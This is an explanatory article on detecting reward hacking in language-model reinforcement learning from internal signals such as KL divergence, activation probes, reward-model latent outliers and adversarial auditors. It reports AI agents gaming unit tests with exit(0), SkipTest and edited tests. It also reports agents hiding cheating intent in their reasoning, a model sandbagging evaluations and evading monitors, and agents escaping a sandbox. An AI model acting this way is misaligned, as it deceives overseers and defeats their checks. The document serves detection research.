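# Detecting reward hacking during training from a model's internal signals

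## Reward hacking and the signals available during training

Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how training computes reward, instead of doing the intended task. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a scoring procedure rates a model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated outputs more likely. Developers train large language models this way to make them more helpful and better at mathematics, programming and using software tools. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, so a model can learn to raise it without doing what they want.

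Developers mostly find reward hacking by having people or another model examine outputs. Newer methods monitor quantities inside the network during training: its layers' activations, the size of those activations, the gradients that update its weights, and the probabilities of outputs it has not yet produced. Developers hope that one of these will change early enough to give a warning.

### One round of training

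A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible responses to each prompt. In each round of training, the policy samples responses to a batch of prompts. Each complete response, or each complete sequence of actions if the model works with tools, is called a rollout. A scoring procedure gives every rollout a number, called the proxy reward. An algorithm then changes the model's weights slightly to make high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the next round begins with the updated policy.

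For open-ended requests the score usually comes from a reward model. People compare pairs of responses, and a separate network learns to give the preferred response of each pair the higher score. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that a person prefers response a to response b at 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))), where r is the reward model's score. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

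average of r − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

The reference model is the policy before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and the developers choose β to set the strength of the penalty for this movement.

Tasks with checkable answers don't need a reward model. In programming, the training environment can run unit tests, which are short programs that call the model's code and compare its results with the expected ones. The rollout gets a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

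A common algorithm for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another. The "advantage" of rollout i, which determines how strongly the update promotes or suppresses it, is

A(i) = (r(i) − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose that eight rollouts attempt a hard programming task and only one passes the tests. The passing rollout gets an advantage of about 2.6, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.4. If four of the eight pass, each passing rollout gets an advantage of only 1. A rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly than a common one, whether it solved the task or cheated. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. When the policy cannot yet solve a task honestly,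 the first hack it finds may therefore be the only behavior available to reinforce.

### How a score and a task come apart

OpenAI observed reward hacking while training a frontier reasoning model on programming tasks, as Baker, Huizinga and colleagues report in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. The agent had to write code that passed unit tests. It found that by calling exit(0), a command that ends a program, it could exploit a bug and leave the environment before all the tests had run. It also learned to skip the evaluation by raising an exception called SkipTest from outside the testing framework. After training reinforced them, both hacks spread to nearly every training environment. The agent also used hacks that worked only on particular problems. It decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution, or read the expected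 values from the test files.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey published in April by a group at Fudan University, give the general form. Let r* be the true objective, which nobody can measure directly, and r̃ the proxy reward. The proxy gap for a prompt x and response y is

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y),

and reward hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards responses that score well on r̃ and badly on r*. A stricter definition, which they cite, reserves the term for cases where optimising the proxy lowers expected performance on the true objective. On that definition a policy that cheats on a tenth of its tasks and improves on all the others might not count. The looser sense is more useful for monitoring, because a developer wants to hear about the tenth.

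In their survey, Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to compression. A reward model reduces many things that people care about to one number, and a unit test reduces them to a pass or a fail, so very different responses can get the same score. They give the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that a flawed evaluator rates equally. The reward curve can't distinguish the two, so any evidence of the difference has to come from the text of the response or the computation that produced it.

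### What there is to measure inside a network

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for that token, typically thousands of numbers long, and passes it to the next layer. These vectors are called activations, or hidden states, and the last layer's vector determines the probabilities of the next token. The model computes activations for every token it reads or writes, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record them.

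Several internal signals are available during training. The simplest is a norm, a single number that measures the size of a vector. The L1 norm, for instance, is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. To find a concept direction, researchers collect examples with and without some property, average the activations in each set, and subtract one average from the other. Projecting a new activation onto the resulting vector gives a rough measure of how much of the property is present. A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect a property in activations from labelled examples. The usual linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the activation and w and b are learned numbers, and converts the result to a probability. Gradients indicate how each weight would have to change to make a given response more or less likely, so they carry information about what an update is about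 to reinforce.

When a reward model supplies the score, detection can also use that model's activations, since an unusual response may produce unusual activations there. Wang and colleagues describe a method that trains an auditor network on the reward model's second-to-last layer to separate genuine quality from exploits. Such methods don't apply when unit tests supply the score, because there is no reward model.

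The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC does not depend on how common hacks are, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but misleading for early warning. For example, if a detector catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest rollouts, about 95 of every 100 alarms are real when half of all rollouts are hacks. When 1% of rollouts are hacks, only about 15 of every 100 alarms are real. The hack rate might be that low at the start of training, when a warning matters most.

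### Structural invariance

Most of these methods rely on structural invariance, the idea that some property of the network's internal representation should stay fixed while the policy behaves as intended, so a change in that property serves as a warning. Wang and colleagues put this most strongly, arguing that monitoring during training must go beyond easily gamed output features and track structural and information-theoretic invariances that are "mathematically difficult for the policy to bypass".

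A policy can drop a telltale phrase or shorten a suspiciously long answer and still collect the same reward, so a detector that relies on the phrase or the length soon stops catching the exploit. If the detector relied on something the exploit requires, such as ignoring the user's prompt, the policy could avoid detection only by giving up the exploit.

But this is a hypothesis, and its two claims need separate evidence. The first is that the property changes when the policy hacks and stays the same when it does not. This is hard to satisfy because reinforcement learning changes the network, and a model that learns a legitimate new skill will also represent things differently. The second is that this link survives when training pushes against it. A signal can satisfy the first claim and fail the second. Wang and colleagues argue for the requirement from the pressures of training, but they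 do not prove that any particular quantity meets it. In the same passage, they warn that signals used to stop training or to shape the loss become "highly susceptible to Goodhart's law", the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their argument does not justify the word "mathematically", and each of the cases that follow is in effect a test of whether the word is justified for a specific quantity.

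### Why KL divergence is a weak alarm

Many training runs already compute the KL divergence from the reference model, a general-purpose measure of how much the model has changed. It is a poor way to detect reward hacking, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose that before reinforcement learning the policy gave a certain kind of response 1% of the time, say code that ends the program before the tests run. Now it gives that kind of response 50% of the time, and within each kind nothing has changed. The KL divergence per response is then

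0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.96 − 0.34 ≈ 1.6 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Over a response of 500 tokens this comes to about 0.003 nats per token. Half of the policy's work has turned into cheating, and the average that a developer would see on a chart has moved in the third decimal place. Rarer starting points hardly help, because the cost grows only with the logarithm of the change. A hack that rises from one response in 10,000 to one in two costs 3.9 nats, or 0.008 per token.

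The KL term in the training objective does not prevent this shift because the penalty is smaller than the gain in reward. If the hack earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the move from 1% to 50% raises the average reward by 0.49. With β at 0.05, the KL penalty for that move is 0.08.

KL divergence also doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. Every figure above would be the same if "ends the program before the tests run" were replaced with "solves the problem correctly". Wang and colleagues make the general point that the measure adds up the probability ratios of individual tokens into one number and treats all deviations alike. They report that policies over-optimise their reward models even under strict KL limits, both in reinforcement learning and in direct preference optimization, a related method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A sudden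 jump in KL can still reveal that a policy has collapsed into something wholly different from the reference model, but most hacks don't require such a large change.

### Three meanings of "before it is visible"

Claims of early detection are hard to compare, because researchers use the word "before" for three different things.

In some work, detecting reward hacking early means detecting it before a response is finished. A probe that reads activations as the model writes might flag a response at token 50 when the cheating code appears at token 400. This gives a developer time to stop the response or leave it out of the update. The hack may already have been common for a thousand training steps, so the flag does not show that the policy as a whole was heading towards hacking.

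Elsewhere, early detection means detection before the hack rate, the share of rollouts that exploit the flaw, starts to rise. The comparison is across training steps. If the signal moves at step 200 and hacks become frequent at step 300, the lead time is 100 steps. Early detection in this sense is the hardest claim to support and the most useful, because the developer could repair the environment before the policy has learned anything from the flaw.

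Finally, a signal can be early in the sense that it changes while rising reward still looks like progress. The outputs may already be full of hacks that a careful reader would notice, but nobody has read them, and the reward curve is rising as it would in a healthy run. A signal that separates real from apparent progress is valuable here even if it appears no earlier than the hacking itself.

Lead time also depends on how thoroughly someone checks the outputs. With a hack rate of 1%, a reader who checks 64 randomly chosen rollouts has a 53% chance of seeing no hack at all. In an experiment with such a small sample, an internal signal may seem to precede the behaviour only because the sample missed earlier hacks. Baker and colleagues noticed the exit(0) hack at the same time as their automatic monitor did. The monitor found the SkipTest hack first, but they thought people would have found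 it soon after.

### Watching a signal and training on it

A developer can use a signal in two ways. In watch-only use, the developer treats it as an alarm but does not let it affect training. In penalty use, the developer feeds it back into training.

The signal can be used as a penalty in two ways. The first subtracts it from the reward, so that a rollout scores r − λs, where s is the signal and λ its coefficient. The update then favours responses that happen to produce a low reading. The second adds the signal to the loss, which training minimises directly, and calculates how each network weight affects the reading. With a linear probe w·h + b, the update can lower the reading by moving the activations h slightly in the direction opposite to w, with little change in the outputs. Either way, training may remove the behaviour, or it may only stop the monitor from detecting it. The second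 outcome is called circumvention. The term does not imply intent, because the update follows whichever change lowers the penalty while reducing reward the least.

The two uses are not fully separate in practice, because a developer who sees an alarm will respond, perhaps by stopping the run, returning to an earlier checkpoint or patching the environment. Baker and colleagues note that patching only the flaws a monitor finds could slightly favour hacks it cannot find, although they had no evidence of this effect. Still, a person intervening a few times in a run exerts far weaker pressure than a penalty applied in every update. A later section examines what happens when activation probes serve as the penalty.

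### Reading the written reasoning instead

The main alternative to internal signals is the text a model produces. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought in ordinary language before they answer or act, and a second model can read it. In the 2025 work that found the exit(0) hack, Baker and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, a weaker model, to look for cheating in the frontier agent's rollouts while the agent trained. They compared two versions of this monitor on the two widespread hacks, using a simple text search as ground truth. The version given the reasoning as well as the actions caught 95% of the hacks, compared with 60% for the version given only actions and outputs. For exit(0) alone, the figures were 93% and 40%. Precision was similar, at 77% and 81%. These figures probably understate the precision of both monitors, because any other hack they correctly flagged counted as an error.

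The researchers then trained a smaller agent with a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The agent could edit the unit tests, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers classed a rollout as cheating if the tests passed but at least one failed after they reversed the agent's edits. At first, the agent became more capable and cheated no more than the baseline agent. With further training, it kept cheating but wrote reasoning that looked harmless. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) therefore advised developers against applying strong optimisation pressure to the chain of thought.

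That advice protects the written reasoning from one danger, but by September 2026 another had appeared. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model had lower "monitorability" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor was less able to detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its own chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives figures from the system card, the safety document released with the model. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions to alter its chain of thought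 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only tool calls.

These were mostly adversarial tests, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent text. It also judged Astra better aligned than Sol overall, partly because monitors raised about half as many serious flags for Astra in a simulation of 54,000 internal coding tasks. But a drop in flags is hard to interpret when the model also writes down less that a monitor could flag. The system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes that model as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

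OpenAI concluded from the Astra results that developers need ways to audit a model beyond its chain of thought, and Financial Express lists activation monitoring among the alternatives under investigation. A model still produces activations when it acts without writing out its reasoning, though a detector may not interpret them correctly.

### What developers report about their own training runs

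OpenAI has also begun to say what evidence it wants before and during a training run. On 29 September 2026, it published initial guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage, covering alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI asks developers to avoid reinforcing reward hacks, keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought, and run live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. It also described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" that it is building towards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. OpenAI acknowledged that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among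 the processes the company had introduced, and said that it evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with activation classifiers, which inspect the model's internal activity at every sampled token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning that involves tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, and estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Its stated targets are unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, which don't include reward hacks such as passing unit tests by writing a stub.

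A fuller description followed on 29 October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains that activation probes form the first of four layers and that OpenAI tunes them to miss as little as possible, which causes false alarms. Frontier reinforcement learning runs skip this layer, which the article attributes to the probes' sensitivity, and go straight to a model that reads the agent's conversation, reasoning and tool use. OpenAI therefore now relies first on text in the runs where an internal signal might catch reward hacking as it develops. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the same post, adds that the company is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag.

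OpenAI has released results for the system as a whole. In July 2026 its agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Diario TI reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour with the new monitors running, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. No independent validation of the replay has been published. In September, during a real training run, the monitors took 15 minutes to catch a model using DNS queries, the lookups that translate web addresses, to reach the internet from an isolated environment. Neither result measures reward hacking or isolates what the activation probes contributed.

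Other published uses of probes aim to detect misuse by users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both described systems in which low-compute probes screen traffic and language models examine what the probes flag, but *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* notes that both systems address misuse and do not address the possibility that reinforcement learning teaches a model to evade the probe. OpenAI appears to have published no detection rate, false-alarm rate or lead time for an internal-signal monitor of reward hacking in its own large training runs. It is unclear whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind uses such a monitor in training, since the probe systems described above screen for misuse.

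## Outliers in a reward model's latent space

Academic groups have published more about internal signals than large developers, and some of these groups study the reward model instead of the policy. A reward model turns a prompt and response into a vector, called a latent representation, and computes the score from that vector. Two responses with the same score can therefore have very different vectors.

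*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which extends a 2024 conference paper, develops this idea into a method called InfoRM. The method trains a reward model so that, in its latent space, hacked responses land far from the reference model's responses. A standard statistical test for outliers can then count the hacked responses while the policy trains.

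### A reward model with a bottleneck

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so its activations carry information about length, tone, formatting and many other features besides quality. Some of these features correlate with people's preferences. For instance, annotators often favour detailed answers, so a reward model can learn to score longer answers higher, and the policy then gets more reward by padding its answers.

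InfoRM limits how much information reaches the score. It uses an information bottleneck, a training objective that favours a representation for predicting a target and penalises it for whatever else it retains about the input. Let X be the text that the reward model reads, S its latent representation and Y the annotator's preference. Training looks for the representation that maximises

I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y).

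Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is high when the representation predicts the preference. The second term measures how much the representation retains about the text beyond what the preference accounts for, and β sets the size of the penalty for retaining it.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for text, so Miao and colleagues maximise a lower bound. For each response, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent dimension, of which there are 128 or 256. The latent value is s = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. A small network g turns the vector s into a score. For a chosen response w and a rejected response l, training maximises

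log [1/(1 + exp(g(s_l) − g(s_w)))] − β × (K_w + K_l).

The first part is the Bradley–Terry formula for ordinary reward models. K is the KL divergence between the response's latent distribution and a standard normal, and each dimension contributes

½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds no penalty, because it is noise unrelated to the response. A dimension with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 adds a penalty of about 2.3 nats, or 0.23 when multiplied by a β of 0.1. The encoder therefore learns to use a dimension only when doing so reduces the prediction loss by more than the penalty it adds.

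The objective does not distinguish a good reason for a preference from a feature that merely correlates with it. If longer answers win more often in the data, length predicts Y and the first term favours keeping it. In experiments on Llama2-7B, policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than policies trained with a standard reward model, so the compression helped with this bias, but the mathematics does not guarantee that it will help with others.

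### Measuring how far a response has moved

To build a baseline, Miao and colleagues pass the reference model's responses through the InfoRM encoder and calculate the mean m and covariance matrix Σ of the resulting vectors. The covariance matrix records how much the vectors vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. The Mahalanobis distance D of a new response s from this cluster is given by

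D² = (s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m).

It measures distance relative to the usual spread in each direction, so a small move in a direction where reference responses hardly vary can produce a larger distance than a large move in a direction where they vary a lot.

Suppose that the latent space has only two dimensions, the cluster is centred on (0, 0), the variances are 1 and 4, and the dimensions are uncorrelated. For the point (3, 2),

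D² = 3²/1 + 2²/4 = 10,

and for the point (1, 4),

D² = 1²/1 + 4²/4 = 5.

The second point is farther from the centre in ordinary distance (4.1 versus 3.6), but the first is farther in Mahalanobis distance because it lies three standard deviations out along the narrow dimension.

A significance test converts the distance into a p-value, the probability that a reference response would lie at least as far out as the new one. If the reference vectors follow a d-dimensional normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. In two dimensions, the p-value is exp(−D²/2), which is about 0.007 for (3, 2) and about 0.08 for (1, 4). At a threshold of 0.01, the test flags the first point but not the second.

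The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses with p below 0.01. A policy identical to the reference model should have a MOP of about 1%, so a developer looks for a rise above that level. A small rise is easier to detect in a larger sample. Among 1,000 responses from an unchanged policy, the test would flag about 10, give or take 3. If 1% of the responses were hacks and the test caught them all, it would flag about 10 more, which is a visible rise. With 200 responses, the expected count would go from 2 to 4, which could easily be chance.

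MOP replaced the Cluster Separation Index from the conference version of InfoRM. That index grouped the policy's responses into clusters and summed the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest reference response, weighted by cluster size. The sum grows with the number of responses and their distance, so it has no natural threshold. MOP always lies between 0 and 1, and it has a stated false-alarm rate if the normal distribution fits.

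### The evidence that hacks are outliers

Miao and colleagues experimented with four open models: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each on example conversations to produce the reference model, trained reward models on Anthropic's public data about helpfulness and harmlessness, and then trained policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

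GPT-4 labelled which responses were hacks. Its prompt defined a hack as a response that was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. Across all four models and 15 datasets, the responses labelled as hacks lay well outside the reference cluster in InfoRM's latent space and had much larger Mahalanobis distances. The policy's other responses stayed close to the cluster.

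The link between outliers and hacks depends on both the distance measure and the bottleneck. On one dataset with Llama2-7B, Miao and colleagues replaced Mahalanobis distance with ordinary distance and with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of vectors, but neither separated the hacks from the other responses. They also repeated the analysis in the latent space of a standard reward model, where the responses were more scattered and many outliers were not hacks. A developer therefore cannot assume that the link holds in the reward model they already use.

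During training with a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and later rose sharply. Miao and colleagues tracked it on three datasets for every model, and on all 15 for Llama2-7B. GPT-4's preference for the trained policy over the reference model also fell in the later stages of this training, which supports the view that something had gone wrong. But Miao and colleagues did not measure how many training steps separated the rise in MOP from the first hacks or from the fall in quality. The results support early detection only in the sense that MOP can rise while the reward still appears to show progress.

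### Early stopping and a penalty

Miao and colleagues trained a Llama2-7B policy with a standard reward model and used MOP only to decide when to stop training. In GPT-4's comparisons on two datasets, the stopped policy was substantially better than one trained to the end, and also better than one trained with a KL penalty. A developer can thus use InfoRM as a monitor even when another reward model supplies the reward, though this requires running a second large network on the responses.

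MOP also helped in choosing β. It stayed low when β was 0.1 or higher but rose late in training when β was lower, which suggested that the bottleneck was then too loose. Separate comparisons of response quality also favoured 0.1.

The penalty version, called Information Bottleneck Latent regularization (IBL), subtracts the distance from the reward. The policy maximises the average of

r − γ × D,

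where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a KL penalty, which also discourages harmless changes of wording, IBL allows any wording that the encoder places near the reference cluster.

IBL's benefits varied with the type of prompt. On the harmlessness prompts with Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with InfoRM and IBL in 39.2% of comparisons and the one trained with InfoRM alone in 16.3%, with ties in the rest. On the helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM alone had already removed most visible hacking, the margin was only 28.2% to 24.2%. Compared with InfoRM and a KL penalty, InfoRM and IBL did far better on helpfulness (57.0% to 13.0%) but only slightly better on harmlessness (30.0% to 24.2%).

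MOP also stayed low in the runs with IBL, but this is weak evidence that hacking had stopped. IBL penalises the same distance that MOP measures, so training should lower MOP whether or not it removes the hacks. GPT-4's labels are a better check because the penalty does not use them, and they also showed fewer hacks. The penalty therefore seems to have reduced the three faults listed in the prompt. The experiments don't show whether the policy learned other hacks that lie inside the reference cluster.

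Miao and colleagues also offer a theoretical justification. Suppose that the reward is a linear function θ·h of the latent vector h and that the true weights θ lie within some margin of the estimated ones. The lowest reward consistent with that uncertainty is

θ̂·h − √B × √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h),

where θ̂ is the estimate and B sets the size of the margin. Maximising this worst case is called pessimistic reinforcement learning. Its second term becomes the IBL penalty once the distance is measured from the cluster's mean instead of from zero.

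The derivation requires strong assumptions. It treats the chosen and rejected responses as independent draws from the same distribution, although InfoRM trains its encoder to separate them. It also assumes a linear reward, whereas InfoRM computes the reward with a small neural network. Miao and colleagues introduce the change of centre without deriving it. The derivation shows why a penalty of this shape is reasonable, but it does not prove that a response far from the cluster is a hack.

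### From an outlier to a hack

A high MOP shows that many responses are unusual compared with the reference model's responses in the reward model's latent space. It could be wrong to conclude from this that the policy is hacking, for several reasons.

InfoRM monitors the reward model, which receives only the finished text, so it cannot detect a difference between what the policy computes and what it writes. In the experiments, GPT-4 could recognise every labelled hack by reading the response, so they cannot show that InfoRM detects anything a careful reader would miss. InfoRM does provide a continuous measurement without needing a second model to judge each response.

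Reading a separate network also has the advantage that the encoder stays fixed while the policy trains, so updates to the policy cannot change the encoder's latent space. The policy can change the reading only by changing what it writes. The latent space is therefore a firmer basis for structural invariance than the policy's own activations, which every update can alter.

Good responses can also leave the reference cluster as the policy learns legitimate new skills. In these experiments, the responses that GPT-4 did not label as hacks stayed near the cluster, which is evidence against this concern. But the test was mild, with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters trained on ordinary conversation for one pass through the prompts. A policy that learned a new way of solving problems might produce good responses much further from the cluster.

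MOP can rise sharply when the policy's responses become only slightly more varied overall, because small changes accumulate over many dimensions. With 128 dimensions, normally distributed responses have an average D² of 128, and the 1% threshold is about 168. If training increased the variance in every dimension by 10%, or the standard deviation by about 5%, MOP would rise from 1% to about 7% without any hacking. If the variance grew by 20%, MOP would reach about 22%.

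The false-alarm rate also depends on the latent vectors being normally distributed, which is only roughly true of real ones. Miao and colleagues deal with this by keeping only the samples within a high-probability region around the centre. They also apply a mapping to the vectors that makes hacks stand out more. Filtering can make the reference cluster look tighter than it is. In the two-dimensional example, if the developer estimates the covariance from only the closest 95% of reference responses, the estimated variances shrink by about 16%, and the test flags about 2.1% of all reference responses instead of 1%. A developer can avoid assuming a normal distribution by running the test on a fresh batch of reference responses and setting the threshold where it flags 1% of them. That corrects the false-alarm rate for the reference model, but not for an improved policy.

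The labels are another weak point. One language model assigned them using three criteria, and it also judged which policies wrote better responses. The three faults it looked for are all easy to spot, and none resembles code that exploits a unit test. Miao and colleagues show the separation in plots but do not give an AUROC, so their detector is hard to compare with others.

A later experiment by another group tests the premise that the bottleneck makes hacking rare. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used InfoRM as a baseline on mathematics, where final answers could be checked. Before reinforcement learning, the policy solved 66.9% of the test problems that resembled its training data. After training with InfoRM, it solved 48.0%, and its accuracy on the hardest of these test sets fell from 53.3% to 24.9%. The predicted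 reward diverged sharply from the true accuracy.

The usual measure of a reward model, how often it picks the better of two solutions, did not reveal the collapse. InfoRM picked the better one in 66.1% of cases and the standard reward model in 67.9%, yet the standard reward model's policy did not collapse. Yang and colleagues were testing a competitor's method, and other settings might have worked better. They also did not measure MOP, which might have detected the collapse. Still, their result shows that a policy can hack a reward model that has a bottleneck, and that evidence from conversation does not automatically apply to mathematics.

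### Training a detector against a hacker

InfoRM looks for anything unusual, while another approach trains a classifier on examples of hacks. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) generate these examples by training one model to hack. This is the auditor method that the Fudan survey describes.

The method has two stages, and the reward model stays frozen in both. In the first stage, a policy called the Hacker learns to get high rewards, while a classifier called the Auditor reads the activations in the reward model's second-to-last layer. For each response, the Auditor outputs A, its estimate of the probability that the response is genuine. The Hacker maximises the average of

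r + λ log A − β × KL,

so it gains reward by finding exploits that the Auditor does not recognise. The Auditor then trains on those exploits.

Not every high-scoring response from the Hacker is an exploit, so Beigi and colleagues need a way to choose the negative examples. For each prompt they take a chosen and a rejected response from the preference data. The vector from the rejected response to the chosen one shows the direction in which quality improves, at least locally. They give each Hacker response the score

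S = (1 − C) × G.

C is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the vector from the rejected response to the Hacker's response. G is the amount by which the Hacker's reward exceeds the chosen response's reward, divided by the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, or zero if there is no excess. If the rejected response scores 0, the chosen one 1 and the Hacker's 3, G is 2. If C is 0.1, so that the vector to the Hacker's response is almost at right angles to the preferred direction, S is 1.8 and the response is a strong candidate for an exploit. If C is 0.9, S is only 0.2.

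To keep the contest balanced, the Auditor at first updates after every five Hacker updates, and later only when the Hacker is evading it. It also trains on a store of past exploits so that it does not forget them while learning new ones.

In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward

r × A^γ.

The exponent γ was 2 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy) and excessive length, and 3 for programming. When γ is 2, a response with A at 0.89 keeps about 79% of its reward, and one with A at 0.21 keeps about 4%. The formula assumes that rewards are positive, because multiplying a negative reward by a small number would move it closer to zero and so raise the reward for a suspected hack.

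The results for Llama-3.1-8B, as Beigi and colleagues report them, were as follows.

| Measure | Reference model | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | PPO with Auditor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Response length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 157 |
| Programs that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 18.4% |
| Problems solved on held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 38.4% |

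The Auditor reduced all three kinds of hacking without lowering the rate of solved problems. Part of the benefit came from the Hacker's examples, since retraining the reward model on them also helped. But a policy trained with the retrained reward model still gamed the tests 32.3% of the time, compared with 18.4% with the Auditor. The 18.4% rate is still almost five times the reference model's. Beigi and colleagues argue that freezing the Auditor is safe because it has already faced an opponent trained to evade it, but the remaining hacks show that the protection is incomplete.

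The Auditor detected reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for length and 0.84 for programming. In a separate comparison, Beigi and colleagues selected 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The reward barely distinguished the two groups, averaging 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor's scores averaged 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits, while those of GPT-4, which saw only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34.

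They also report error rates that look better than the AUROC figures. For sycophancy, the false-positive rate was 6.8% and the false-negative rate was 8.6%. On a single test set, those rates would imply an AUROC of at least 0.85, because a random exploit and a random genuine response would both fall on the correct side of the threshold in 0.914 × 0.932, or about 85%, of cases. The two results must therefore describe different sets of responses, and the lower AUROC is the safer estimate of general performance.

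Miao and colleagues found that outliers in a standard reward model's latent space don't reliably indicate hacks. The Auditor's success partly resolves this problem, since a classifier trained on labelled examples can still extract a useful signal from such a network. A simple geometric rule that used only the preferred direction was much weaker, with an average AUROC of 0.64. Beigi and colleagues also built a test set in which genuine responses aligned poorly with that direction and exploits aligned well. On that set, the simple rule's AUROC fell to 0.43, while the full Auditor's fell only from 0.82 to 0.79.

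How well the signal generalises depends on the kind of hack. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or length detected the other with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer to or from programming gave only 0.55 to 0.62, not far above chance. The weak transfer counts against the idea that reward hacking produces one common pattern in a reward model. It also limits the method's use as an early warning, since developers most need warning of unfamiliar hacks. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also miss failures that follow the preferred direction or come from faults in the preference data.

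### Separating what should affect the reward

CausalRM, which Yang and colleagues tested against InfoRM, also works on a reward model's latent representation. It divides the information between two vectors instead of compressing everything into one. The reward depends only on the first, which is meant to hold the causes of people's preferences. The second is meant to hold features such as length and style.

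Several training objectives shape this division. The first vector has to predict preferences, with a penalty on the information it holds, as in InfoRM. A small network is trained to reconstruct the original activations from both vectors together, which prevents the encoder from throwing information away. Another network is trained to predict preferences from the second vector. A technique called gradient reversal adjusts the encoder to make those predictions worse, so that the second vector becomes useless for predicting preferences.

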